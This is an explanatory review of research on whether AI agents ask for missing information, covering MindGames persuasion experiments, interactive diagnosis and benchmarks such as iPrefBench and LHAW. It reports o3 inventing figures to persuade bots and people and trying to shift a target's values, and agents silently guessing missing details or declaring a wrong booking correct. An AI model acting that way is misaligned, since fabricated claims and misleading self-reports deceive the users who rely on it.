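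In one of the games it lost, o3 asked about the bot's values late. It opened by praising proposal A for speeding up the development of language models and raising public trust, and it gave the bot four facts before asking, in its fourth message, whether the bot counted faster development and more trust in A's favour. The bot replied that it disliked both. o3 still argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner and that more trust would bring more scrutiny, but the bot couldn't take these arguments into account. Later o3 told the bot that A's effect on safety was more than three times as large as its other effects. It made this up, since the effects in the game have no sizes, and the bot didn't change its choice.

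In the education scenario, one human persuader got the bot to switch to option A with just four messages. The persuader used the first two to ask what the bot was choosing and what it liked and disliked, and the next two to compare the effects of options A and C on student achievement and economic competitiveness, in terms that suited the bot's odd dislikes.

Models could also win without learning anything. In one HIDDEN game that o1-preview won, it wrote that it understood how important public trust was to the bot. The bot moved to A in reply. Two messages later, o1-preview asked what the bot valued, and it turned out that the bot disliked public trust. Moore and colleagues think most of o1-preview's wins in HIDDEN were lucky in this way.

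o1-preview reached a sink state, where it had told the bot too much to win, in about an eighth of HIDDEN games and almost no REVEALED games. Disclosing facts blindly therefore lost it some games, but it lost at least 80% of its HIDDEN games, so most of its losses had some other cause. Usually it had probably failed to find the two facts that would have helped. Moore and colleagues don't report how often o3 reached a sink state, but it may well have done so more often, since it disclosed 5.3 facts per game and the bot began with only four gaps in its knowledge.

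### Changing the instructions

The 2025 experiment also included four variants of HIDDEN, each with a different way of encouraging players to ask. Only models played them, and each model played just 20 games per variant.

In the first, the researchers removed all references to minds by making the persuader a scientist who needed an automated screening system to approve an experiment with rare metals, and by avoiding words like "think" and "believe" in the instructions. In the second, they added a hint to the instructions, with sample questions such as "How much do you like attribute A?" and an assurance that the answers would be truthful. In the third, they showed the model a complete sample game in which a persuader asked about everything and then disclosed only what was needed. The sample had the same cover story as the game that followed but different values and facts.

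In the fourth variant, the model had to fill in a form on each turn instead of conversing freely. It had to choose whether to ask about the bot's values, knowledge or current ranking, to disclose facts, or to do several of these at once.

All four variants led o1-preview to ask about everything in more of its games. The hint didn't raise its success rate. The sample game raised it to about 60%, and the menu to about 80%, roughly its usual score in REVEALED. Both rates are far above its normal score, but 20 games (about 12 wins with the sample and 16 with the menu) are too few to show that the menu worked better. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models asked more under every variant, in some cases in every game, but never won more often. This is unsurprising, since they could seldom use the answers even when the screen displayed them.

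These results rule out the simplest version of the 2025 explanation, that the models would win if they asked. They also show that o1-preview could win HIDDEN games when the set-up guided it through asking. But the menu changed several things at once. It reminded the model on every turn that it could ask, explained how the bot breaks ties, and did not allow rhetoric. It also removed a source of error, because the bot no longer needed a language model to interpret the persuader's messages.

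### Two styles of theory of mind

In 2026 Moore and colleagues proposed two styles of theory of mind to explain the difference between people and o3. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, as Grace had to do to get Harold to the food truck. An associative theory of mind predicts behaviour directly from cues, without modelling what happens in between. On this account, people in HIDDEN notice gaps in their model of the target and ask questions to fill them before they intervene, while o3 looks for matches between the target's preferences and the facts it has, which works well when the preferences are on the screen.

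The scoring rules support part of this account, because a persuader in REVEALED can win by matching. It should mention everything the bot would like about A and dislike about C, and leave out the rest. This strategy always includes the needed facts and excludes the spoilers, and repeating facts the bot already has does no harm. A persuader that can follow it therefore doesn't have to think about how beliefs produce choices.

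But the same recipe works in HIDDEN if the persuader first asks which proposal the bot prefers and what it likes. The human persuader in the education game did almost exactly this and never asked what the bot knew. Anyone could memorize those two questions and use them in every game. Moore and colleagues treat above-chance success in HIDDEN as the signature of planning theory of mind, though they concede that their baseline doesn't rule out simple rules of thumb. People's 29% success rate is therefore weaker evidence of a causal model than it first appears. This objection applies less to the finding about o3, because o3 didn't follow a script even though one would have been enough to win.

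Its failure could still have several causes. Moore and colleagues list limits in multi-step planning, limits in working memory, difficulty keeping track of what it knows, a mismatch with an uncooperative partner, and errors in the program that sorted the messages.

Memory seems the least likely of these. A persuader may have to track up to seventeen pieces of information, which is a lot for a person, but a model can reread the whole conversation. o1-preview and o3 also handled a similar amount of information well in REVEALED.

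Trouble tracking its own knowledge would fit o3's behaviour better, since the model kept disclosing facts before it knew which ones would help. It would also fit Ackerman's finding that models answering immediately recognized a teammate's ignorance much more reliably than their own. The best models did well on Slater and colleagues' planning tasks, so the researchers suspect that failures in real situations may come from other demands, including metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. On this view, o3 might have an adequate model of the bot but a poor sense of when that model was complete.

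The partner's behaviour makes a difference. Language models have learned from many conversations in which people offer relevant information unasked, which the bot doesn't do. When people took the bot's place, o3 won about half of its HIDDEN games. It could still have questioned the bot, which would have answered truthfully, but the results with people suggest that 6% is close to the worst case.

The last possibility is classifier error. GPT-4o sorted the messages, and the bot responded only to what GPT-4o found in them. Moore and colleagues had one person check 74 messages from their three experiments. GPT-4o missed disclosures in 8 of the 34 messages where the rater found them, and appeals in 3 of 17. It only once found a disclosure or appeal that the rater did not. The bot will therefore have failed to register some of what persuaders told it and to answer some of their questions. But missed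 disclosures would also have hurt o3 in REVEALED, where it won 65% of games. Missed appeals matter mainly in HIDDEN, and at this rate they could explain only a small part of the drop.

In comparing the three experiments, Moore and colleagues divide the task into eliciting the target's mental states and computing which disclosures will change its choice. They conclude that o3 is good at the computing and bad at the eliciting. This is a more modest claim than the theory of two styles, and the data support it better because it doesn't depend on whether o3 has a causal model of anyone.

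### Drawing out a patient's symptoms

If models are generally bad at eliciting information, they should also struggle when the missing information doesn't concern anyone's beliefs or values. Long, Bao and Wei (2026) tested ten models on medical diagnosis in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*. They took 1,000 cases from five sources, ranging from examination questions to published reports of rare diseases, and used a language model to split each case into separate facts. In the static condition, the model being tested reads all the facts and gives a diagnosis. In the interactive condition, it has up to 16 turns to gather them. On each turn it can ask a simulated patient about symptoms and medical history, request test results from a second program, or give its diagnosis. The patient reveals at most two facts per answer.

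Long and colleagues score the final diagnosis, and they also measure how much of the evidence the model obtained:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\hat{E} \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of relevant facts in the case and $\hat{E}$ is the set the model collected. A model that obtained 12 of 30 relevant facts would have 40% coverage.

Averaged over all ten models and five sources, the success rate fell about 20 percentage points, from 52.8% with the full case to 33.0% when the models had to gather the evidence. GPT-5 had the highest success rate in both conditions, but its rate still fell by 17 to 38 points depending on the source, with the largest drop on rare diseases. The table gives averages over the five sources for four of the models.

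| Model | Correct with the full case | Correct after gathering evidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 22.3% | 50.1% |

Models that reason better from evidence do not necessarily gather more of it. GPT-5-mini diagnosed better than DeepSeek-v3.2 when both were given the full case, but when they had to collect the evidence themselves, GPT-5-mini gathered much less of it and fell behind. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, collected more of the relevant facts than GPT-5 but used them much less well.

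A low coverage score isn't always a fault. The measure treats every relevant fact as equally important, but a good doctor may reach the right diagnosis from a few telling symptoms. A model also couldn't easily have collected everything, because the cases from hospital records contained about 43 facts on average and it had only 16 turns, at two facts per answer. Still, on the two hardest sources, successful diagnoses had higher coverage than failed ones, so at least some of the missing evidence probably mattered.

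The hidden information in this study consists of symptoms, medical history and test results. The patient knows some of it, but the diagnosis depends on the facts, not on what the patient believes or wants, and a model could gather most of them with a checklist. The study therefore can't show whether models look for hidden mental states. It does weaken the argument that o3 failed in HIDDEN because it lacks a causal model of other minds, since models also fail to collect plain facts when they don't need such a model. The drop was much smaller than o3's, but missing information also matters less in diagnosis. A doctor with half the evidence can often still make a good guess, whereas a MindGames persuader who doesn't know the bot's values has little basis for choosing what to say.

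Long and colleagues also tested whether different models could do the asking and the reasoning. In their method, REFINE, one model only gathers evidence. A second organizes the evidence, forms a diagnosis and checks whether the evidence supports it. If not, it tells the first model what is missing and sends it back for more. GPT-5-mini's success rate was 40.7% without REFINE and 51.5% when it filled both roles. With Qwen2.5-7B asking the questions and GPT-5-mini doing the rest, the rate rose to 58.2%. Swapping the two models' roles lowered it to 27.1%. GPT-5-mini could tell what was missing well enough to direct another model's questions, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was better at getting the answers.

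## Human partners, and how much people themselves ask

In two further MindGames experiments, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people, who can volunteer information and be persuaded by arguments. o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in these experiments while asking almost no questions.

### Assigned values and real ones

In Experiment 2, the researchers gave a human target the same partial facts and assigned values that the bot would have had. The target chose a proposal before reading any messages and again at the end. Targets earned a dollar for choosing the best proposal by their assigned values, and human persuaders earned a dollar for winning. Nobody knew whether the other player was a person or o3.

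In Experiment 3, the targets kept their own values. They first completed a survey on whether they wanted each attribute to increase, stay the same or decrease. The researchers turned the answers into likes and dislikes. Persuaders in REVEALED could see the survey answers. Here a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

| | HIDDEN: persuaded | HIDDEN: appeals per game | REVEALED: persuaded | REVEALED: appeals per game |
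|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, people | 34% of 44 games | 1.6 | 35% of 62 | 1.4 |
| Experiment 2, o3 | 51% of 43 | 0.4 | 66% of 35 | 2.2 |
| Experiment 3, people | 37% of 57 | 1.3 | 54% of 48 | 1.3 |
| Experiment 3, o3 | 43% of 23 | 0.6 | 94% of 18 | 1.1 |

o3's leads over people in HIDDEN were not statistically significant, but both its scores there were far above the 6% it managed against the bot. In Experiment 2 it also asked more than five times as often when the answers were already on its screen as when they were missing.

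### Replaying the games to the bot

To see how the persuasion worked, Moore and colleagues applied the bot's scoring rule to the facts that the persuader had disclosed in each conversation and calculated which proposal the bot would have chosen.

In the AI-policy game from the previous section, the target starts out preferring C and the persuader wants A. Suppose the persuader discloses only that A speeds up development, then argues warmly for A. A and C are now tied under the target's values. A person might well pick A at that point, but the bot keeps its earlier choice in a tie, so the replay counts the game as lost.

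In HIDDEN, o3's success rate in Experiment 2 dropped from 51% (22 games) to 2% (one game) in the replay. o3 had almost never told its targets the particular facts that would have made A the best choice by their values.

However, the 2% is not a good measure of o3's ability. Human persuaders also scored 2% in the replay, although people recruited from the same website had won 29% of their HIDDEN games against the real bot. A persuader whose partner has already agreed has no reason to look for the one extra fact needed to persuade the bot. The REVEALED games, where o3 could see what its targets knew and valued, show a similar drop. o3 would have won only 17% of the replays, compared with 65% when it actually played the bot.

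### Why people were easier to persuade

Ties could account for about half of the difference. Across all 184 games that the researchers kept from Experiment 2, persuaders won about 45% against people and would have won about 4% against the bot, a gap of about 40 percentage points. People and the bot chose differently in 39% of games. In 20% of all games, their choices differed but were equally good on the facts disclosed. The instructions told targets to listen to the other player, and when two proposals were equally good, targets lost nothing by choosing the one the persuader wanted.

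In the other 19% of games, the target's choice was better than the bot's when judged on all the facts, including those the target hadn't seen. This can happen because the persuader's proposal is sometimes good for the target too. In the AI-policy game, A scores 1 and C scores 0 once everything is known, though B scores 2. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3's success was not due to human error, since the bot's choice was almost never the better one. I don't think this follows, because a target who moved from C to A for a bad reason would also score better on this measure. Later in the paper, they allow that persuaders may have exploited errors in reasoning.

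People also volunteer information. A target who asks which option would do most for the environment has revealed a preference without being asked. o3 would then not have needed to do the part of the task it was worst at. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used what people volunteered to choose the right facts, those facts should also have persuaded the bot in the replay.

People can also be moved by arguments that the bot would ignore. In one HIDDEN game about school lunches, o3 wanted proposal B and the target preferred A. The target objected that A was good for animal welfare and kept student choice high, which told o3 what mattered to them, though o3 hadn't asked. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to eat less healthily and throw food away. It had already claimed that A would waste 15–20% of the food, a figure it invented, since the game contains no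 facts about waste. The target said they were beginning to change their mind, and settled on B.

In part of its reply, o3 tried to make choice itself look bad, and so to change what the target values. Experiment 3 gave persuaders more opportunity to do this, and the gap between real and replayed success was wider there. With both conditions combined, o3 persuaded 66% of targets but would have persuaded 12% of bots, while human persuaders persuaded 45% of targets and would have persuaded 4% of bots.

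Moore and colleagues also suggest that the volume of information may have swayed people, but their own statistical controls don't support this. o3 did write more, at about 254 characters per message in the HIDDEN games of Experiment 2, compared with about 89 for people. But after controlling for who the persuader was and which condition they played in, longer messages were associated with less success in Experiment 2, and the number of facts disclosed made no detectable difference in either experiment.

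### Exclusions and small samples

In Experiment 2, the researchers dropped 182 of the 366 completed games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. Targets therefore chose correctly about half the time, whereas someone picking at random from three proposals would be right a third of the time. If each target either worked out the answer or guessed, only about a quarter worked it out, and about half of the remaining games had a target who guessed correctly. Real mistakes don't always fit these two categories, but many of the remaining targets may not have fully understood the values they were supposed to defend, which would probably make them easier to persuade.

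Experiment 3 has a worse problem, because its survey was only slightly better than chance at predicting what people would choose. The researchers collected 422 games, of which 52 were incomplete, and dropped another 224 because the target's first choice did not fit the survey. That left 146, or 39% of the completed games, which makes the replay hard to interpret. The first choice also fitted the survey in 51% of the games with human persuaders but in only 25% of the games with o3. Nobody had sent a message yet, so the two groups of targets must have differed from the start.

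o3's 94% in REVEALED is 17 wins in 18 games. Two findings from Experiment 3 disappear when the dropped games are put back: that o3 did better in REVEALED than in HIDDEN, and that seeing the target's mental states helped o3 more than it helped people. The second also fails a standard correction for testing seven hypotheses at once. On the other hand, putting the games back makes o3's lead over people in the HIDDEN games of Experiment 3 significant, even after the correction. Its lead in REVEALED is significant with or without them, though without them it just misses significance after the correction.

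So o3 was probably at least as persuasive as an ordinary person, even though it asked fewer than one question per HIDDEN game on average. An agent's success with people is therefore not evidence that it found out what they think. Some of o3's partners told it without being asked, and others agreed for reasons that had little to do with what they knew or valued at the start. Simulated users who offer their preferences freely create the same difficulty. To learn whether an agent asks, a researcher has to count its questions or give it a partner who volunteers nothing.

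### Asking less of cooperative partners

Human persuaders also asked much less when their partners were people. In HIDDEN they made 6.1 appeals per game to the bot, 1.6 to people with assigned values and 1.3 to people with their own values. Moore and colleagues suggest that reasoning explicitly about another mind takes effort, so people do it only when nothing easier will work.

That may be right, but o3's appeals fell as well, from 4.7 to 0.4 and 0.6. The bot may also have encouraged questions. Whenever it found neither a fact nor a question in a message, it replied that it would answer questions about what it knew or liked, and there was no such notice with human targets.

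People and o3 differ more clearly in how they respond to missing information. When the partner was the bot, both asked more in HIDDEN than in REVEALED, and the difference was larger for people. When the partner was a person playing assigned values, human persuaders asked about equally often in both conditions, while o3 asked far less in HIDDEN, where it knew less, than in REVEALED.

### Imagining another person's view

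Someone who doesn't ask can try to imagine the other person's point of view. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of interpersonal judgement to 336 people, and about two-thirds expected that telling participants to imagine the other person's point of view would make them more accurate. The researchers then ran 24 experiments in which they gave some participants this instruction and let others judge as they normally would. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting which films or activities another person would like.

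The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy. Averaged over these experiments and one more, it lowered accuracy slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It tended to make people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In tests by Gong and colleagues, prompting language models to take the user's perspective also helped little on practical tasks.

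In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining with asking. They recruited 104 couples who had been together ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements.

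| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking improved accuracy only on the statements that the couple had discussed, partly because the researchers deliberately used statements on which knowing one opinion is little help in predicting another. Even people who asked about every statement got fewer than half exactly right, because they still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number.

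The right-hand column is more surprising, because people who had just heard their partner's opinions were not significantly more confident than people who had guessed. Every group also greatly overestimated its score. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, likewise concludes that asking directly is the most widely effective method and that people largely can't tell when they are using an effective one. If guessing feels about as reliable as knowing, confidence is a poor guide to when to ask. Ackerman's models had a comparable weakness.

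The experiment can't tell us how readily couples ask each other things, because the researchers told them whether to ask.

### How often people ask

People often ask for clarification in ordinary conversation. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal talk among family and friends in 12 languages and found 2,053 such requests, about one every 1.4 minutes. The listener might say "Huh?", ask "Who?" or offer a guess, such as "She had a boy?" People tended to use the most specific form they could, even though "Huh?" is less work for the person asking. These requests concern what somebody has just said, but Dana's agent would need to ask about something she left out, which people seem to do less reliably.

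*It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) paired strangers for 15-minute typed chats to get to know each other. Participants asked an average of 6.7 questions, and a quarter of them asked about four or fewer. In a second study, the researchers told some participants to ask at least nine questions and others to ask at most four, and gave their partners no instruction. Afterwards everyone predicted how much their partner liked activities such as reading and cooking. Those told to ask many questions predicted significantly better than those given no instruction. Among participants given no instruction, those who asked more questions also predicted better.

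This evidence that asking caused the learning is weaker than it looks. The participants restricted to four questions did no worse than those left to themselves, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of the frequent askers. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* reports that an independent audit later found several minor reporting errors in the article but confirmed its conclusions.

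Huang and colleagues also analysed recordings of speed dates and found that the best predictor of how much a person asked on one date was how much they asked on others. They took this to mean that question-asking is a fairly stable trait. *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, a reanalysis of the same dates, disputes this and treats asking as dependent on the pair. The fall in human appeals across the MindGames experiments fits the second view better, although different people took part in each experiment.

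Professionals whose work depends on knowing what another person has in mind don't always ask either. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (2018) analysed 112 recorded medical consultations. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, doctors asked patients why they had come in only a third of them, and when they did ask, they interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds. Primary care doctors asked in 49% of visits and other specialists in 20%, though some specialists may have already known the reason, for instance from a referral letter. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* points out that other studies have found quite different rates, partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

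Negotiators could gain from asking more. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number never realized that some of their interests were completely compatible with the other side's, and so settled for worse deals than they could have had. Those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, told some negotiators to seek information about the other party's interests or to provide information about their own. Either instruction helped them judge the other party more accurately and led to agreements that were better for the two sides together, even when only one side was instructed.

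### What to expect of an agent

Human behaviour is therefore a low standard in some respects. People lost most of their HIDDEN games against the bot, and Thompson's negotiators did better when told to exchange information. An agent that asks as often as a typical person could still miss much of what it needs to know. But asking less than people do is not necessarily a fault, since people ask little when their partners volunteer information.

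It makes more sense to judge an agent by whether it asks for the information it is missing. Dana's agent should ask for the party size if she left it out, even if most owners would forgive a wrong guess, but not if she already gave it. Researchers should therefore record what the agent learned from Dana separately from whether she was happy with the table.

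## Noticing what a user has left unsaid

Dana's agent has to notice that she hasn't said how many people are coming before it can ask. Ning and colleagues' iPrefBench measures this separately from whether the agent gets the task right. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps, and every request leaves something out. The researchers decided in advance where the agent could get each missing detail. It can infer some, such as the usual restaurant, from a log of 3,051 past events. Others, such as tomorrow's party size, are "ask-only", meaning only the phone's simulated owner can supply them.

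Human reviewers checked this classification and, where the log contained weak or mixed evidence of a preference, edited it until the preference was clear. iPrefBench therefore mostly avoids the ambiguous cases that are more common on real phones. For example, if Dana has booked for four on most Fridays but not all, reasonable people could disagree about whether her agent should ask.

### Ask recall and ask precision

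Ask recall is the share of the ask-only details that the agent requests. Ask precision is the share of its requests that obtain a new ask-only detail. For task $t$, let $U_t$ be the set of ask-only details, $Q_t$ the list of separate requests the agent makes, including repeats, and $E_t$ the set of ask-only details that it requests at least once. Then:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}$$

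The restaurant task has two ask-only details, the time and the party size. Taken alone, it would give these scores:

| What the agent asks | Requests | New details | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What time, and for how many?" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| "What time?" | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| "Which restaurant, what time, and for how many?" | 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| The same, and later "What time was that?" | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
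| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

The formulas add up all 130 tasks before dividing, so a task on which the agent asks nothing lowers its recall but doesn't change its precision. An agent can therefore score well on precision by asking only when the need is obvious. In 54 of the tasks nothing is ask-only, so any question lowers precision.

| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks fully right | Ask-only choices right | Ask recall | Ask precision |
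|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

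Part of the gap between 91.6% and 47.7% for Claude Opus 5 comes from the scoring. The first figure includes partial credit, while the second counts only tasks in which the agent met every criterion, and there are about five per task. In a fairer comparison, with partial credit throughout, Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the actions and got 76.3% of the inferable choices and 51.3% of the ask-only choices right. All seven agents did worse on ask-only choices than on inferable ones.

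The recall figures are consistent with a total of 113 details that an agent could learn only by asking. Claude Opus 5 made 76 requests, 50 of which obtained something it needed. If that total is right, it never asked about the other 63 details. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 17 requests in 130 tasks.

Some agents got many more ask-only choices right than they asked about. Kimi K3 requested 15.9% of the details but made 39.3% of the choices correctly. The two figures are averaged differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Kimi K3 presumably guessed a fair number of the choices correctly, even though the researchers had tried to choose values that differed from the apps' defaults.

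The agents' instructions told them to message the owner, and not to guess, when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it from the log. They also had little trouble wording their questions, nearly all of which a language-model judge rated as clear and answerable.

### Defaults and guesses

Ning and colleagues read every failed run by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and distinguished two ways of getting an ask-only detail wrong. In a "silent default", the agent never treats the detail as open and leaves the app's prefilled value in place. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", accepted the app's dates without considering that the owner might have dates in mind. In a "silent guess", the agent recognizes that the detail is open and chooses a value itself. When the owner wanted a ride "with friends", one agent assumed there would be at most four people and booked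 a car that was one seat short.

Only the silent default is a failure to notice what the user left unsaid. In a silent guess, the agent notices the gap but guesses instead of asking, so it belongs to the next step, judging whether to ask. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning often contains the question "should I ask?", followed by a justification for guessing.

An agent can check its work without noticing that the request left out details. In one task, the user wanted a Japanese dinner for three at 7:30 but didn't mention the party size or the time. The agent kept the default party size of two and took the first free slot, at 7:00. It then reviewed the booking page, wrote "Everything matches the request," which was literally true, and confirmed the booking.

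Agents asked more questions when an obstacle interrupted the task. In the 13 tasks where the owner's preferred option was unavailable, for instance because a shop had sold out, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. A missing party size doesn't interrupt the task, because the booking app supplies a number.

Giving agents more of the owner's log didn't help them notice details they could learn only by asking, which may be because a longer log makes it easier to find something that resembles an answer. Agents did ask fewer questions about things they could look up, so their precision rose. But their recall did not improve, and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 33.6% with no log to 21.2% with all of it.

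### What a clarification phase gains and costs

The researchers then added a phase before the task in which the agent had to read the request and the log, list the choices that depended on the owner and couldn't be settled from the log, and write one question about each. It received the answers before using the phone.

| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 with the phase | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with the phase |
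|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Ask precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Requests, worked out from the percentages | 48 | 226 | 34 | 128 |
| Requests that obtained nothing new | 19 | 130 | 10 | 50 |

The jump in recall is strong evidence that the models could recognize most of the missing details but didn't look for them on their own. Similarly, the reminder in SimpleToM raised scores without giving the models any new facts.

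With the phase, Sonnet 5 obtained 67 more details but made 111 more useless requests, while Qwen3.8-27B obtained 54 more details and made only 40 more useless requests. Sonnet 5's owner would get an average of one useless request per task, and whether the extra correct bookings are worth that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Sonnet 5 still failed almost half the tasks despite asking about 85% of the ask-only details, partly because the phase did not improve its inferable choices. It still got about a quarter of those wrong.

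### Taking information out of complete requests

In iPrefBench, the researchers decided which details an agent could do without. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, settled this by experiment. They start from tasks whose instructions are complete and which current models can usually manage, at least in part. A language model then splits the instructions into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores: how likely the task is to fail without it (criticality), and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1, and together they set the piece's priority for removal:

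$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A detail that is vital but half guessable scores 0.5. A vital detail that nobody could guess scores 1. After taking out one or two pieces, the researchers run agents on the shortened task several times and sort it by what happens:

| Class | What happened in repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed |
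| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, but the runs ended in different states |
| Benign | Every run reached the same successful end |
| New task | Every run failed in the same way, and a language-model judge found that it had done what the shortened request asked |

The last class covers shortened requests that are complete but mean something different. Without its age range, "find me all users between the ages of 18 and 34" becomes "find me all users". An agent that carries out this request has overlooked nothing, so Pu and colleagues discarded such tasks. They kept 285 shortened tasks, drawn from a test of tool use (MCP-Atlas), a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and a set of repairs to real programs (SWE-Bench Pro).

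When agents could ask a simulated user questions, some did so far more often than others. The table gives the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

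Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in about three-quarters of the tool-use and office runs but in only 11% of the coding runs, so a model doesn't have one fixed tendency to ask. Some of the drop is reasonable, because the coding set contains more benign tasks and an agent can often work out what a programmer wanted by reading the program. But Sonnet 4.5 probably missed some useful questions too. It solved 79% of the shortened coding tasks in at least one of three attempts whether or not it could ask a user, while GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

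Users' answers also helped on the tool-use tasks, but they didn't fully make up for what the researchers had removed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the complete tasks. On the shortened versions, it solved 47% without a user to ask and 78% with one. The perfect score on the complete tasks is partly due to selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that this model and two others could solve.

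How information goes missing also affects what agents do. Pu and colleagues either deleted a detail outright or replaced it with something vague, such as "the file". Vague wording often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail sometimes left a gap they could notice.

Agents also responded to what they were told about the user. Across 300 tool-use runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions under the ordinary instructions, 266 when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. How often it asked in the standard test therefore depends partly on the instructions.

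Earlier work on coding agents had already measured how much a user's answers can help. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes information from SWE-Bench Verified, another collection of real software faults to repair, and tests separately whether agents detect that something is missing, ask a targeted question, and use the reply. The largest improvement from interacting with a user, compared with working alone, was 74%, and typical gains were smaller. The figure appears to be relative, in which case an agent that solved 20% of the problems alone would solve about 35% with a user's help.

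### Asking, assuming or going ahead unaware

An agent that notices a gap in a request can ask about it, guess silently, or state an assumption and continue. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted how often "deep research" agents did each in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. These agents search the web, read sources and write a long report with references. A misunderstanding wastes a lot of time, because the user may discover it only after reading the report.

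To learn what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent over two weeks. They compared the first version of each question with the version that got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained something new. It added limits such as a period or a place in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a request about the answer itself, such as a comparison, in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets. The table shows how the agents responded when every kind was missing. Each cell gives the percentages of runs, rounded to whole numbers, in which the agent asked, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing.

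| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0 / 13 / 87 | 1 / 13 / 86 | 1 / 51 / 48 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1 / 6 / 93 | 1 / 16 / 84 | 2 / 18 / 80 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18 / 8 / 74 | 13 / 14 / 73 | 13 / 33 / 55 |

The low asking rates are not surprising, since nobody had told the agents that a user's question might be incomplete. The agents also had no tool for consulting the user, so they could ask only by submitting a question instead of a report. GPT-5.4 still did this in more than one in eight runs.

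The high "unaware" rates should be read with more caution. Wen and colleagues checked that each shortened question still read naturally but, unlike Pu and colleagues, didn't discard questions that had become new tasks. One original question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis. Without "moderate-to-severe", the question is still complete, and DR Tulu's answers received full marks for both versions. Another asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When "a fungus" replaces the name, the question is plainly incomplete. DR Tulu discussed two possible interpretations, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The "unaware" column combines cases like the first, where there was little to notice, with cases where the agent missed something.

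Still, the agents' scores fell by 26% to 65% when their reports were judged against the original question. But for the two agents whose reports contain references, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. A user can therefore receive a well-documented report on a slightly different subject, and the references won't reveal the mistake.

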